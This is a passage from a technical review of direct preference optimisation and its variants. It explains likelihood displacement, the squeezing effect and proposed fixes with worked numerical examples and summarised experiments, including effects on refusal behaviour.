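On a single pair, distillation still fixes only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. But a reward model can score responses that nobody has labelled, so developers could add a pair that compares refusal A with the harmful answer. If the pairs cover every possible response, the loss has the same optimum as RLHF with that reward model. The quality of the result then depends on how well the reward model judges unfamiliar responses.

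A "pessimistic" version adds a penalty proportional to KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). This is the reverse of the divergence in RLHF, and it becomes large when the trained model rarely gives responses that the reference model often gave. In the three-response example, it is 0.88 for the refusing model and 2.55 for the harmful one. Fisch and colleagues combine this penalty with several reward models, so that training doesn't depend on the errors of a single one.

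They tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2. A separate reward model, which tended to favour long summaries, relabelled all the pairs and served as the standard of quality. The team then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

When the longer summary won in half the pairs or fewer, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO. The version with five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias, was generally the best. Adding the KL penalty to ordinary DPO brought no benefit over distillation. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which the team had not skewed, the five-model version beat the starting model in 65.8 per cent of comparisons, compared with 64.2 per cent for DPO. These results are good evidence that distillation helps when the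 labels are biased, but they show little about refusals.

### Why some fall is expected

A preferred response can become less likely without anything having gone wrong. From the definition of the KL divergence,

average over y from π_ref of log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

The right-hand side is negative unless the two models are identical. Any change to the model must therefore lower the average log probability of responses sampled from the reference model. If developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, those responses resemble its own samples, so we should expect them to become less likely on average too. Rafailov et al. made this argument in "From r to Q*" (2024).

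For example, suppose the reference model gives 100 differently worded refusals a probability of 1 per cent each. After training, half have a probability of 1.9 per cent each and half have 0.1 per cent each. The average log probability of these refusals has fallen by 0.83, but the model still refuses every time.

The identity holds for harmful changes too. In the three-response example, the average falls for both trained models, though further for the harmful one. To know whether a fall matters, we have to check which responses became more likely. We also can't use the identity for off-policy pairs from sources that the reference model doesn't imitate.

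Consistent with this argument, Asadi and colleagues found in experiments that making the preferred response more likely did not always produce the best model. The best performance usually came when some responses outside the training pairs became more likely, and they suggest studying which ones.

### Constraining the absolute probabilities

Their own repair adds a second condition, so that each pair fixes two quantities instead of one. The simplest version keeps the total probability of the pair at its reference value:

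π_θ(y+ | x) + π_θ(y− | x) = π_ref(y+ | x) + π_ref(y− | x)

If A must be 50 times as likely as B in the three-response example, A ends with a probability of 0.784 and B with 0.016, while the harmful answer stays at 0.20. Another version keeps the sum of the log probabilities of y+ and y− constant. The implicit rewards then add up to zero, so y+ gains as much log probability as y− loses.

In practice the method adds a small penalty for breaking the condition instead of enforcing it exactly. The team applied it to GPT-J and to supervised fine-tuned versions of Zephyr 7B and OLMo 13B, and reported better results than DPO, as judged by another language model. The version based on log probabilities did better than the one that preserves the pair's total probability, even though only the second would prevent probability from moving to other responses.

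Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, concentrate on the dispreferred response. They mapped the DPO loss for a pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and found that it was lowest when y− was close to zero, almost regardless of y+. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the trained model's probability of y− in the loss with a mixture:

λ · π_θ(y− | x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y− | x)

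The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability. Once y− is rare, the loss can therefore fall much further only if y+ becomes more likely. In the three-response example with λ = 0.5, the loss starts at 0.69, falls to 0.63 for the refusing model, and rises to 0.78 for the harmful one.

Cho and colleagues prove that y+ keeps at least 1 − λ of its reference probability as long as every update lowers the loss. Their proof covers a dataset with a single pair. In ordinary training, an update that helps one pair can raise the loss on another. The optimum for a single pair gives y+ all the probability, so the method avoids the dangerous extreme, but a model at that optimum would always repeat y+.

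A more familiar remedy is to add the supervised fine-tuning loss on y+, multiplied by a constant, but Cho and colleagues find that the constant is hard to choose. With β = 0.1 and a constant of 1, the supervised term pushes the probability of y+ up at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does. In their maps of the loss, constants of 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix the original problem, while a constant of 10 favoured models far from the reference.

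### When the model cannot represent the target

Many models can have the same DPO loss, yet the model that the derivation aims for may not be one that training can reach. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that the derivations of DPO and IPO both assume an unrestricted choice of probabilities.

In the one-parameter example from Gopalan and colleagues, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. When the dataset mostly compares A with C, DPO favours A over B, so A gains probability and B loses it even though B is the better response. They regard this as more extreme than likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response can become less likely but still gains relative to the dispreferred one.

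More data from the same source or a better optimisation algorithm would not help, because the result already assumes unlimited labels that follow the true rewards and training that reaches the minimum of the loss. But the mix of comparisons matters. If most of them were between A and B, the model would learn to favour B.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that RLHF with a limited model can respond to only part of the reward, so many reward functions lead to the same RLHF solution, at least near the reference model. AuxDPO gives each response in the data an adjustable extra reward, and allows only combinations of extra rewards that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged.

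In the example, this means A and B must receive the same extra reward, while C's can take any value. The loss can then fit all the comparisons exactly. The implicit rewards become −0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. Adding the extra rewards of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 gives the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. B is now more likely than A, whichever pair is most common in the data. For a language model, a penalty term enforces the restriction approximately.

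Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the UltraFeedback preferences and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions across many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before preference training, 27.1 per cent after DPO, 31.7 per cent after IPO and 39.3 per cent after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's gain is large, but MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, so we can't assume a similar effect on refusals. The theory also applies only when β is large, and developers commonly use small values such as 0.1.

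### Over-optimisation and other divergences

Training for too long can also cause over-optimisation, which typically sets in as the model's KL divergence from the reference model grows. Rafailov and colleagues suspected this when their dialogue win rate dipped. A falling DPO loss doesn't show when to stop training.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries for up to four passes through the data. They compared DPO with two methods that replace the KL penalty, χPO and their own SquaredPO. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's summaries beat the starting model's:

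| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, the average log probability of the preferred summaries fell from the start. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely during the first pass, 99.6 per cent became less likely again in each of the next three. The early fall did no visible harm, since DPO had the highest win rate after one pass, but the later falls came with much worse summaries. The number of passes is only a rough proxy for KL divergence.

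Both alternatives belong to a family of penalties called f-divergences. Let t be the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The penalty is the average of f(t) over the reference model's responses, for some function f. With f(t) = t log t it is the KL divergence. The DPO logit for a general f is

u = β · [ f′(t+) − f′(t−) ]

where f′ is the derivative of f, and t+ and t− are the ratios for the two responses.

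The chi-squared divergence uses (t − 1)², which penalises large increases in a response's probability especially heavily. Used alone, it could give some responses zero probability, which would break the derivation of the loss. χPO therefore combines it with the KL divergence, which gives f′(t) = log t + t. Because of the added t, models with the same probability ratio between y+ and y− can have different losses. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, the loss is 0.47 for the refusing model and 0.53 for the harmful one.

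Pipano and colleagues set out two conditions for a good choice of f. First, its derivative must go to minus infinity as t approaches zero, which ensures that the optimal model gives every response some probability and that the DPO derivation works. Second, f must reach its minimum at a value of t that is 1 or more. They call functions that meet the second condition displacement-resistant.

The second condition arises because the DPO loss would be exactly the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. Training could then increase the probability of other responses without a penalty. If one of those has a reward at least as high as those in the pair, the optimal model lowers the probability of both responses in the pair, relative to the reference model, to the point where f is lowest or below it. For the KL divergence, that point is t = 1/e, so both responses fall to 37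 per cent of their reference probability or less. χPO also fails the condition, because its f is lowest at about 0.57.

SquaredPO uses f(t) = (log t)² / 2, which is lowest at t = 1 and meets both conditions. Its loss resembles DPO's, except that β is divided by t separately for each response. If a preferred response's probability falls to a tenth of its value under the reference model, its β becomes ten times as large, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model.

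The second condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but Pipano and colleagues do not show that it is sufficient. The three-response example suggests why it may not be, since SquaredPO still fixes only one number per pair. With β = 0.1, the loss is about 0.54 both when the probabilities of A, B and the harmful answer are 0.75, 0.103 and 0.147, and when they are 0.05, 0.0272 and 0.9228.

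SquaredPO reduced displacement in the experiments. Preferred summaries still became less likely, but by less than under DPO, and only 4.2 per cent of those that became less likely during the first pass continued to do so in every later one. After one pass, scores on general benchmarks were almost the same as DPO's. However, SquaredPO's summaries were barely better than the starting model's at any point, so it may have been more stable partly because it changed the model less. The team used standard DPO settings for all these runs and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

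## How pushing a response down concentrates probability on the likeliest one

The DPO loss does not specify which responses gain the probability that a pair of responses loses, but the softmax partly determines this. When training pushes down an already unlikely output, most of the gain goes to whichever output was most likely beforehand. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. It comes from the half of the DPO update that lowers the probability of the rejected response, y−, and it occurs even in a simple classifier with a softmax output.

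### One step on four tokens

Suppose the next token can only be A, B, C or D, and training pushes D down. The gradient of D's log probability with respect to the logit of token i is

∂ log p(D) / ∂zᵢ = 1 − p(D) if i is D, and −p(i) otherwise

A step of size 1 against this gradient lowers D's logit by 0.99 and raises every other token's logit by that token's probability.

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
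|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.683 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.253 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.062 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

A's probability rises by 0.083, although D's was only 0.01 to begin with. Most of the gain comes from B and C, which training did not target. Their logits rose, but A's rose more, and the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In the background section's three-token example, both of the other tokens gained because only one logit changed, whereas a gradient step changes them all.

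For a small step, a token i other than D gains probability only if

p(i) > Σⱼ p(j)² − p(D)

Here the threshold is 0.448, so only A gains. The likeliest token other than D always exceeds the threshold. How many others do depends on the shape of the distribution and on which token training pushes down:

| Probabilities of A, B, C and D before | Token pushed down | Probabilities after one step |
|---|---|---|
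| 0.60, 0.30, 0.09, 0.01 | D | 0.683, 0.253, 0.062, 0.002 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.09, 0.01 | B | 0.809, 0.110, 0.073, 0.007 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.09, 0.01 | A | 0.439, 0.442, 0.108, 0.011 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01 | D | 0.332, 0.332, 0.332, 0.003 |

Pushing down A, the most likely token, makes all the others more likely. Pushing down B makes A more likely, but about nine tenths of A's gain comes from B. When the distribution is nearly flat, pushing down D hardly changes the other tokens' probabilities. The concentration effect is therefore strong when the distribution is peaked and the token being pushed down is already unlikely.

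Both conditions become more pronounced as training continues. After three steps against D, A has a probability of 0.864, B has 0.116 and C has 0.020. The push doesn't fade by itself, because each step lowers the target's logit by one minus its probability, which is largest when that probability is near zero. When training raises a token instead, the change in its logit shrinks to zero as its probability approaches 1.

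In DPO, the weight σ(−u) reduces the push as the gap widens, but slowly. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.12 when y− is about 485 million times less likely relative to y+ than it was under the reference model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", for which the loss is already small but the weight is often too large to stop them being pushed down further.

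### What the preferred response changes

The example leaves out the half of the update that raises y+. Suppose y+ continues with B and y− with D after the same preceding text. The two halves then act on the same four logits, and the terms containing p(i) cancel. B's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and the others stay the same. B's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.540 and A's falls to 0.398, so no squeezing occurs at the first token where the two responses differ.

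After that token, the model conditions on different preceding text for each response, so the two halves of the update act on different distributions. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing dominates when the preceding texts are dissimilar enough. They prove results only for the downward push on y−, in a classifier with fixed features, and leave the interaction between the two halves to future work. That interaction depends partly on how similarly the model represents the two responses.

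### How an update on one response reaches others

To follow an update through a real language model, Ren and Sutherland split its influence into three factors. Let s be the text in the training example and o any other text whose probability we want to follow. After a small step of size η,

change in log probabilities at o ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, s) · G(s)

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at the training text. In supervised fine-tuning, G is the model's probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. In DPO, G has one such term for y+ and another, with the opposite sign, for y−, both multiplied by β and the weight σ(−u).

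K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how much a change in the logits at s carries over to the logits at o. It is large when both sets of logits depend on the same parameters in similar ways. Finally, A converts changes in logits into changes in log probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities. In the four-token example, s and o are the same position, and the subtraction in A makes B and C less likely.

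The analysis assumes that the relative influence of one text on others stays fairly stable during training. The researchers checked this directly on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The full calculation would take too much computation for language models, so they tracked a lower bound on the influence instead and found that it was also fairly stable.

### Fourteen kinds of response

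Ren and Sutherland tested the theory on Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 examples each from Anthropic's preference data and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they followed the log probabilities of 14 kinds of response:

- the model's own answer from before training;
- y+, y− and three rephrasings of each, some of which kept the meaning and some only the format;
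- preferred answers to other prompts, from the training set and from the test set;
- an unrelated English sentence, and two kinds of scrambled text.

During supervised fine-tuning, the preferred response, y+, became steadily more likely. The probability of many similar responses rose at first and then fell, while that of preferred answers to other training prompts kept rising. The researchers suggest that this could explain why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with material from another.

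Under DPO, nearly every tracked response became less likely, though in several models y+ rose briefly before it fell. As the theory predicted, y− fell faster than its rephrasings, and y+ fell more slowly than its rephrasings. Rephrasings of y+ also fell more slowly than rephrasings of y−, although the model had not been trained on either. The gap between y+ and y− widened throughout.

To find out where the probability had gone, they fed the model the text of y+ one token at a time and recorded the log probability of the model's most likely next token at each position. The sum of these log probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. The log probability of y+ rose less during supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90.

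This is good evidence that DPO made the model's next-token distributions more peaked, as squeezing predicts. But the likeliest tokens at successive positions may not form a coherent answer, because the model predicts each one from the preceding text of y+, not from the likeliest tokens at earlier positions. The measurement therefore doesn't identify any complete response that became more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the sharper distributions could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO. They did not measure refusals or harmful answers.

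If squeezing favours the most likely output, its effect on safety should depend on what that output is. It could strengthen the refusal in a model that already tends to refuse a dangerous request, but in a model that tends to comply, it could strengthen the harmful answer even when the preferred response in the dataset is a refusal.

### Fine-tuning on both responses first

Ren and Sutherland found that the log probabilities of the tracked responses fell faster during DPO after longer supervised fine-tuning on y+. They compared no fine-tuning, one pass through the data and ten passes, with the same learning rate for fine-tuning and DPO, and the fall was fastest after ten passes. Long fine-tuning had made the model's distribution more peaked, which is one of the conditions for strong squeezing.

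Their remedy, which they call "extend", is to fine-tune on both y+ and y− and then run DPO as usual. The fine-tuning makes y− likely before DPO begins, so pushing it down takes probability from a peak, as in the row of the second table where training pushes down A. In their experiments, the log probability of the likeliest tokens dropped at the start of DPO and then rose more slowly than without this change. The probabilities of other responses also fell more slowly.

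ChatGPT and Claude 3 compared the resulting answers with those of a model fine-tuned only on y+. The two models being compared had each gone through two passes of fine-tuning and then identical DPO training.

| Passes of DPO | Win rate of "extend", judged by ChatGPT | Win rate of "extend", judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

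In general quality, "extend" was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, though the two judges disagreed about how much better. The researchers justify the method partly by noting that y− is often a reasonable answer too. In safety data, y− may be a set of instructions for doing harm, so "extend" would train the model to give those instructions and rely on DPO to reverse that training. Their experiments do not show whether that would be safe.

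### Squeezing and likelihood displacement

Likelihood displacement is the observation that preferred responses become less likely while the loss falls. The squeezing effect is one mechanism that can cause it, though some papers use the two terms interchangeably.

Squeezing and a fall in the probability of the preferred response, y+, can each occur without the other. The preferred response can become less likely because it resembles the dispreferred one, or because it was typical of the reference model. If y+ consists mostly of the model's most likely tokens, squeezing can make it more likely while suppressing the alternatives. A fix that stops y+ from becoming less likely may therefore leave squeezing in place. To check for squeezing, researchers also have to measure the probabilities of the model's most likely output and of unrelated responses.

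Squeezing can also occur in methods other than DPO. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives a fuller account of squeezing and extends it to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links squeezing under GRPO to a model's difficulty in finding new ways to solve mathematical problems. Its method alternates GRPO with a stage that trains the model to imitate a sample of its own earlier answers, especially unlikely ones. With 128 attempts per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 63.3 per cent of one set of competition problems, 10 percentage points more than with GRPO alone. The experiments covered mathematics but not safety.

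### Weakening the push on the dispreferred response

The push on y− causes squeezing, so a natural repair is to limit that push, as Bounded-DPO does. SLiC, which predates DPO, stops pushing once the gap reaches a set size. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) gives each response its own target, slightly above the reference log probability for y+ and slightly below it for y−. At the start of training, SPPO's loss lowers the log probability of y−, and it stops doing so only when y− reaches its target, although Ren and Sutherland describe SPPO as having no push on y−.

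Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, propose a repair that depends on how unlikely y− already is. They multiply the log ratio for y− in the DPO loss by a gate between 0 and 1:

g = σ(α · (s − τ))

In one version, s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in y−, with α = 50 and τ = 0.10. The gate g is 0.99 when s is 0.20, 0.5 when s is 0.10, and 0.08 when s is 0.05. In the other version, s is the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, so a few very unlikely tokens are enough to lower the gate. Training treats g as a constant when calculating the gradient, which prevents the model from reducing the loss by changing the gate.

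The gate weakens the push on y−. It also reduces how much of the fall in y−'s probability counts towards the DPO logit u, so the weight σ(−u) shrinks more slowly and training raises y+'s probability for longer.

The main experiment used Pythia-410M and 5,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs. The table gives average changes in log probability relative to the fine-tuned starting model. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets. DPO-Shift scales down the y− term by the same factor for every pair.

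| Method | Change in gap | Change in y+ | Change in unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| "Extend", then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Under ordinary DPO, the most likely output gained 5.85 while y+ and unrelated responses fell, as squeezing predicts. Gate-DPO stopped the fall in y+ and greatly reduced the fall in unrelated responses. Part of this improvement may come from gentler training, since Gate-DPO widened the gap much less than DPO did. But unrelated responses fell far less under Gate-DPO than under the geometric-mean version and IPO, which widened the gap by the same amount as Gate-DPO.

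The "extend" results agree only partly with those of Ren and Sutherland. Unrelated responses fell less than under ordinary DPO, but y+ fell slightly more.

Mouiche and Bahi also tested three other models, and the size of the problem varied widely. On the Anthropic data, y+ fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. But y− fell by only 0.88 for LLaMA-7B, so DPO had barely changed either response, and the result doesn't show that the model would resist squeezing under stronger training. With the gate, y+ became more likely for all four models on both datasets.

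With two GPT models as judges, answers from the gated methods were preferred to those from their ungated counterparts in 52 to 69 per cent of cases, but the test used only 30 prompts. The paper did not test safety and leaves the balance between safety and helpfulness to future work. That balance matters here because the gate deliberately preserves some of the probability of y−: its log probability fell by 26.35 under DPO and by as little as 7.31 with a gate. A 50-token harmful answer with a geometric mean token probability of 0.10 has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, so the model would almost never produce that exact text anyway. But rephrasings of y− become less likely along with y−, so a weaker push may also do less to suppress similar harmful answers.

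### Curvature-aware training

Another approach keeps the same loss but changes how training minimises it. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) analyse the same simple classifier as Ren and Sutherland, and treat squeezing and displacement as one phenomenon. They show that pushing a token down increases the difference between the model's probabilities and the token's label fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

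Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) corrects for curvature. Before each update, it shifts the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. In the four-token example, the correction reduces the rise in A's logit and increases the rises for B and C. With a correction of strength 1, chosen for illustration, A's probability ends at 0.654 instead of 0.683, and B's at 0.277 instead of 0.253. According to the analysis, pushing a response down requires a shift with the opposite sign from standard SAM's, but the usual way of coding the DPO loss already gives the shift that sign.

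Ordinary SAM nearly doubles the computation, so Luo and colleagues use logits-SAM, which shifts only the output layer and adds 2 to 3 per cent to training time. That layer holds less than 5 per cent of the trainable parameters in their two larger models. When they tracked probabilities in GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, SAM made the preferred responses more likely, slowed the fall in the probability of the dispreferred ones and kept the most likely output from becoming even more likely.

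They then measured general quality, with GPT models as judges:

| Test | DPO | DPO with logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, Anthropic dialogues: win rate against preferred responses | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries: win rate against preferred responses | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard: win rate | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench: score out of 10 | 5.49 | 5.79 |

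The gains are modest and depend on the size of the shift, which the team tuned. With a shift ten times the best value, the win rate on summaries fell to 29.9 per cent, lower than with ordinary DPO.

Luo and colleagues also tested safety. They used on-policy pairs to train Gemma-2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned Google model, and measured how often it refused the unsafe requests in SorryBench. In one comparison, they discarded half of the training pairs using the CHES score, which measures how similarly the model represents the two responses in a pair.

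| Model | Refusal rate on training prompts | Refusal rate on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on CHES-filtered pairs | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO on CHES-filtered pairs, with logits-SAM | 93.2% | 87.7% |

The test rates all match whole numbers of refusals out of 65 prompts. If the test set was that size, DPO refused one prompt fewer than the starting model, and logits-SAM alone refused three more than DPO, a difference too small to rely on. Combining logits-SAM with filtering gave a much larger gain, with 57 refusals against 46 for DPO. Filtering alone raised the refusal rate more than logits-SAM alone did, on both training and test prompts.

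## Why similar pairs make the preferred response less likely

The CHES score that Luo and colleagues used to filter training pairs comes from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). That paper traces likelihood displacement to pairs whose two responses have similar representations in the model. It also finds that the preferred response can become less likely even when the training set is a single pair of one-word answers.

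### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues coined the term likelihood displacement and gave it a precise definition. Displacement has occurred if the loss is lower after training than before and

average of log π_after(y+ | x) < average of log π_before(y+ | x)

where both averages run over the training pairs. The same comparison for one pair shows whether displacement occurred on that pair.

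Displacement is benign if probability moves from y+ to responses that are as good, such as from one polite refusal to another, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as from a refusal to instructions for doing harm.

Displacement is more likely to be benign when a task has many acceptable responses. A mathematical problem has few correct answers, so almost any probability that leaves a correct one goes to a wrong one. Several groups had noticed that DPO tends to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, and Razin and colleagues count this as catastrophic displacement. A harmful outcome is more surprising when the prompt is a dangerous request, because there are many acceptable ways to refuse.

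Displacement also differs from the ranking errors that Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured. In most of Razin and colleagues' experiments, y+ remained more likely than y− even after losing probability.

### Earlier explanations

At least six papers from 2024 had already reported that both responses tend to become less likely during training, but their explanations differed. According to Razin and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues attributed this to limited model capacity and interference between training examples, while Rafailov and colleagues attributed it to the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO.

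*Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) focused on pairs that differ in only a few tokens. It showed in controlled settings that a small edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, can lead to displacement.

Suppose, for example, that y+ is "She has 12 apples left" and y− is "She has 15 apples left". The words "She has" follow identical text in both responses, so they cancel out of the log-probability gap and the update does not act on them. At the number, the update raises the probability of "12" and lowers that of "15", as intended. The problem begins at "apples", whose probability the update raises after "12" and lowers after "15".

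The size of each push on a token's logit is one minus the token's probability. If "apples" has a probability of 0.9 after "12" and 0.8 after "15", the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. The model represents the two sentences almost identically at this point, so both pushes act on nearly the same logit, and "apples" becomes less likely after "12" as well. If the shared ending is long, many small decreases like this can outweigh the increase at "12".

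### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues tested which of the proposed causes were necessary by removing as many as they could. Their prompts gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They trained on one prompt at a time, with a single token for each response, so examples could not interfere with each other and the two responses could not share an ending.

The models were OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each went through one pass of supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 such prompts and then 100 steps of DPO with β = 0.1. The team repeated this with ten randomly chosen prompts for each pair of answers and discarded every run in which the loss rose at any step, so that unstable training could not explain the results. At least five runs remained in each case.

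| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall in probability of preferred token | Gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none notable |
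| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The probabilities are averages over runs. Razin and colleagues report that the preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every run. When the two answers had opposite meanings, probability shifted to variants of the preferred token, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. When the answers had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning sometimes became more likely. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by 0.40 on average within five steps, and "Yes" was among the three tokens whose probability rose most in all eight stable runs.

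The effect was much rarer in Gemma-2B. After five steps, "yes" was among the top three in two of ten runs, with a tiny average gain, and "Yeah" was among them in one.

The falls in the table also look larger than the overall change, because each is the largest drop between any two training steps, not the change from start to finish. In four of the six cases, the preferred token was more likely on average after 100 steps than at the start. For Gemma-2B with "No" over "Never", the gain was 0.84. These four cases do not show displacement by the definition above, which compares the model before and after training. In the other two cases, most of the probability ended up on variants of the preferred word.

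The harmful shifts were also temporary. By step 25, none of the three tokens that gained most in any of the six cases had the opposite meaning, and OLMo-1B had moved from "Yes" to "no" with a leading space. This is only partly reassuring, because in ordinary DPO a model sees each pair a few times, not a hundred, so the early steps may be more relevant.

Neither supervised fine-tuning nor DPO's particular loss was essential to the effect. Without the fine-tuning, Gemma-2B still shifted towards "Yes" in seven of ten runs when trained to prefer "No" to "Never", although OLMo-1B did not. With IPO instead of DPO, "Yes" gained 0.50 on average in OLMo-1B by step 25 but was no longer among the largest gainers by step 100.

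### A toy case with three words

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding, h. It also stores a list of the same length for every token in the vocabulary, called the token's unembedding, or output vector. A token's logit is the dot product of its output vector with h.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the lists have two numbers each, that the vocabulary has three words, and that their output vectors are

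- No: (1, 0)
- Never: (1.5, 0.5)
- Yes: (−1, 0)

The vector for "Never" points in roughly the same direction as the vector for "No" but is longer, and the vector for "Yes" points the opposite way. In the training pair, "No" is the preferred response and "Never" is the rejected one. To raise the logit of "No" relative to that of "Never", gradient descent moves h in the direction of No minus Never, which is (−0.5, −0.5).

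A step of that size changes the logit of "No" by −0.5, that of "Never" by −1.0 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains the most. If h starts at (1, 0), the probabilities develop as follows:

| Steps | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 59% | 5% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 38% | 23% | 38% | 0.64 |
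| 3 | 24% | 9% | 67% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 12% | 3% | 86% | 0.60 |

The probability of "No" rises at first, because "Never" starts with a lot of probability that training can shift to "No". It then falls, even as the loss keeps improving. "Never" acts here as a stronger form of "No", so training the model away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes".

The example holds the output vectors fixed. In real training they also move, which raises the logit of "No" and lowers that of "Never". If that effect is strong enough, "No" doesn't become less likely. Razin and colleagues prove that when h stays fixed and only the output vectors change, training on a single pair of one-token answers can never make the preferred token less likely. Ren and Sutherland derived the squeezing effect in this same setting, so squeezing alone cannot fully explain displacement.

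### The theorems

The general result for one-token responses has the same ingredients as the toy case. Write W₊ and W₋ for the output vectors of the preferred and dispreferred tokens, and p₊ and p₋ for their current probabilities. With very small training steps, the log probability of y+ changes at the rate

w · [ m − (1 − p₊ + p₋) · (W₊ · W₋) − Σ p(z) · W_z · (W₊ − W₋) ]

The sum runs over all other tokens z. The factor w is positive, and for DPO it equals β · σ(−u), the weight from the gradient of the loss. The term m is never negative and always pushes y+ up:

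m = (1 − p₊) · ‖W₊‖² + p₋ · ‖W₋‖² + (1 − p₊ + p₋) · ‖h‖²

The probability of y+ can fall when the output vectors of the two answers have a large dot product, which makes precise the idea that similar answers cause displacement. It can also fall when likely tokens have output vectors that point in the direction of W₊ − W₋.

That same direction determines which tokens gain. For any token z outside the pair, the log probability changes at the rate

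w · [ W_z · (W₊ − W₋) + c ]

where c is the same for every such token. In the toy case, W_z · (W₊ − W₋) is 0.5 for "Yes".

The gains don't have to go to words similar to y+, even though output vectors often reflect meaning, because W₊ − W₋ can point well away from W₊. Razin and colleagues split this difference into a part along W₊ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in all six of their main cases. For Gemma-2B with "No" preferred over "Never", its length was 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the part along W₊. This helps explain why unrelated tokens gain, but not why tokens of opposite meaning in particular would, and those seldom gained in the Gemma-2B case.

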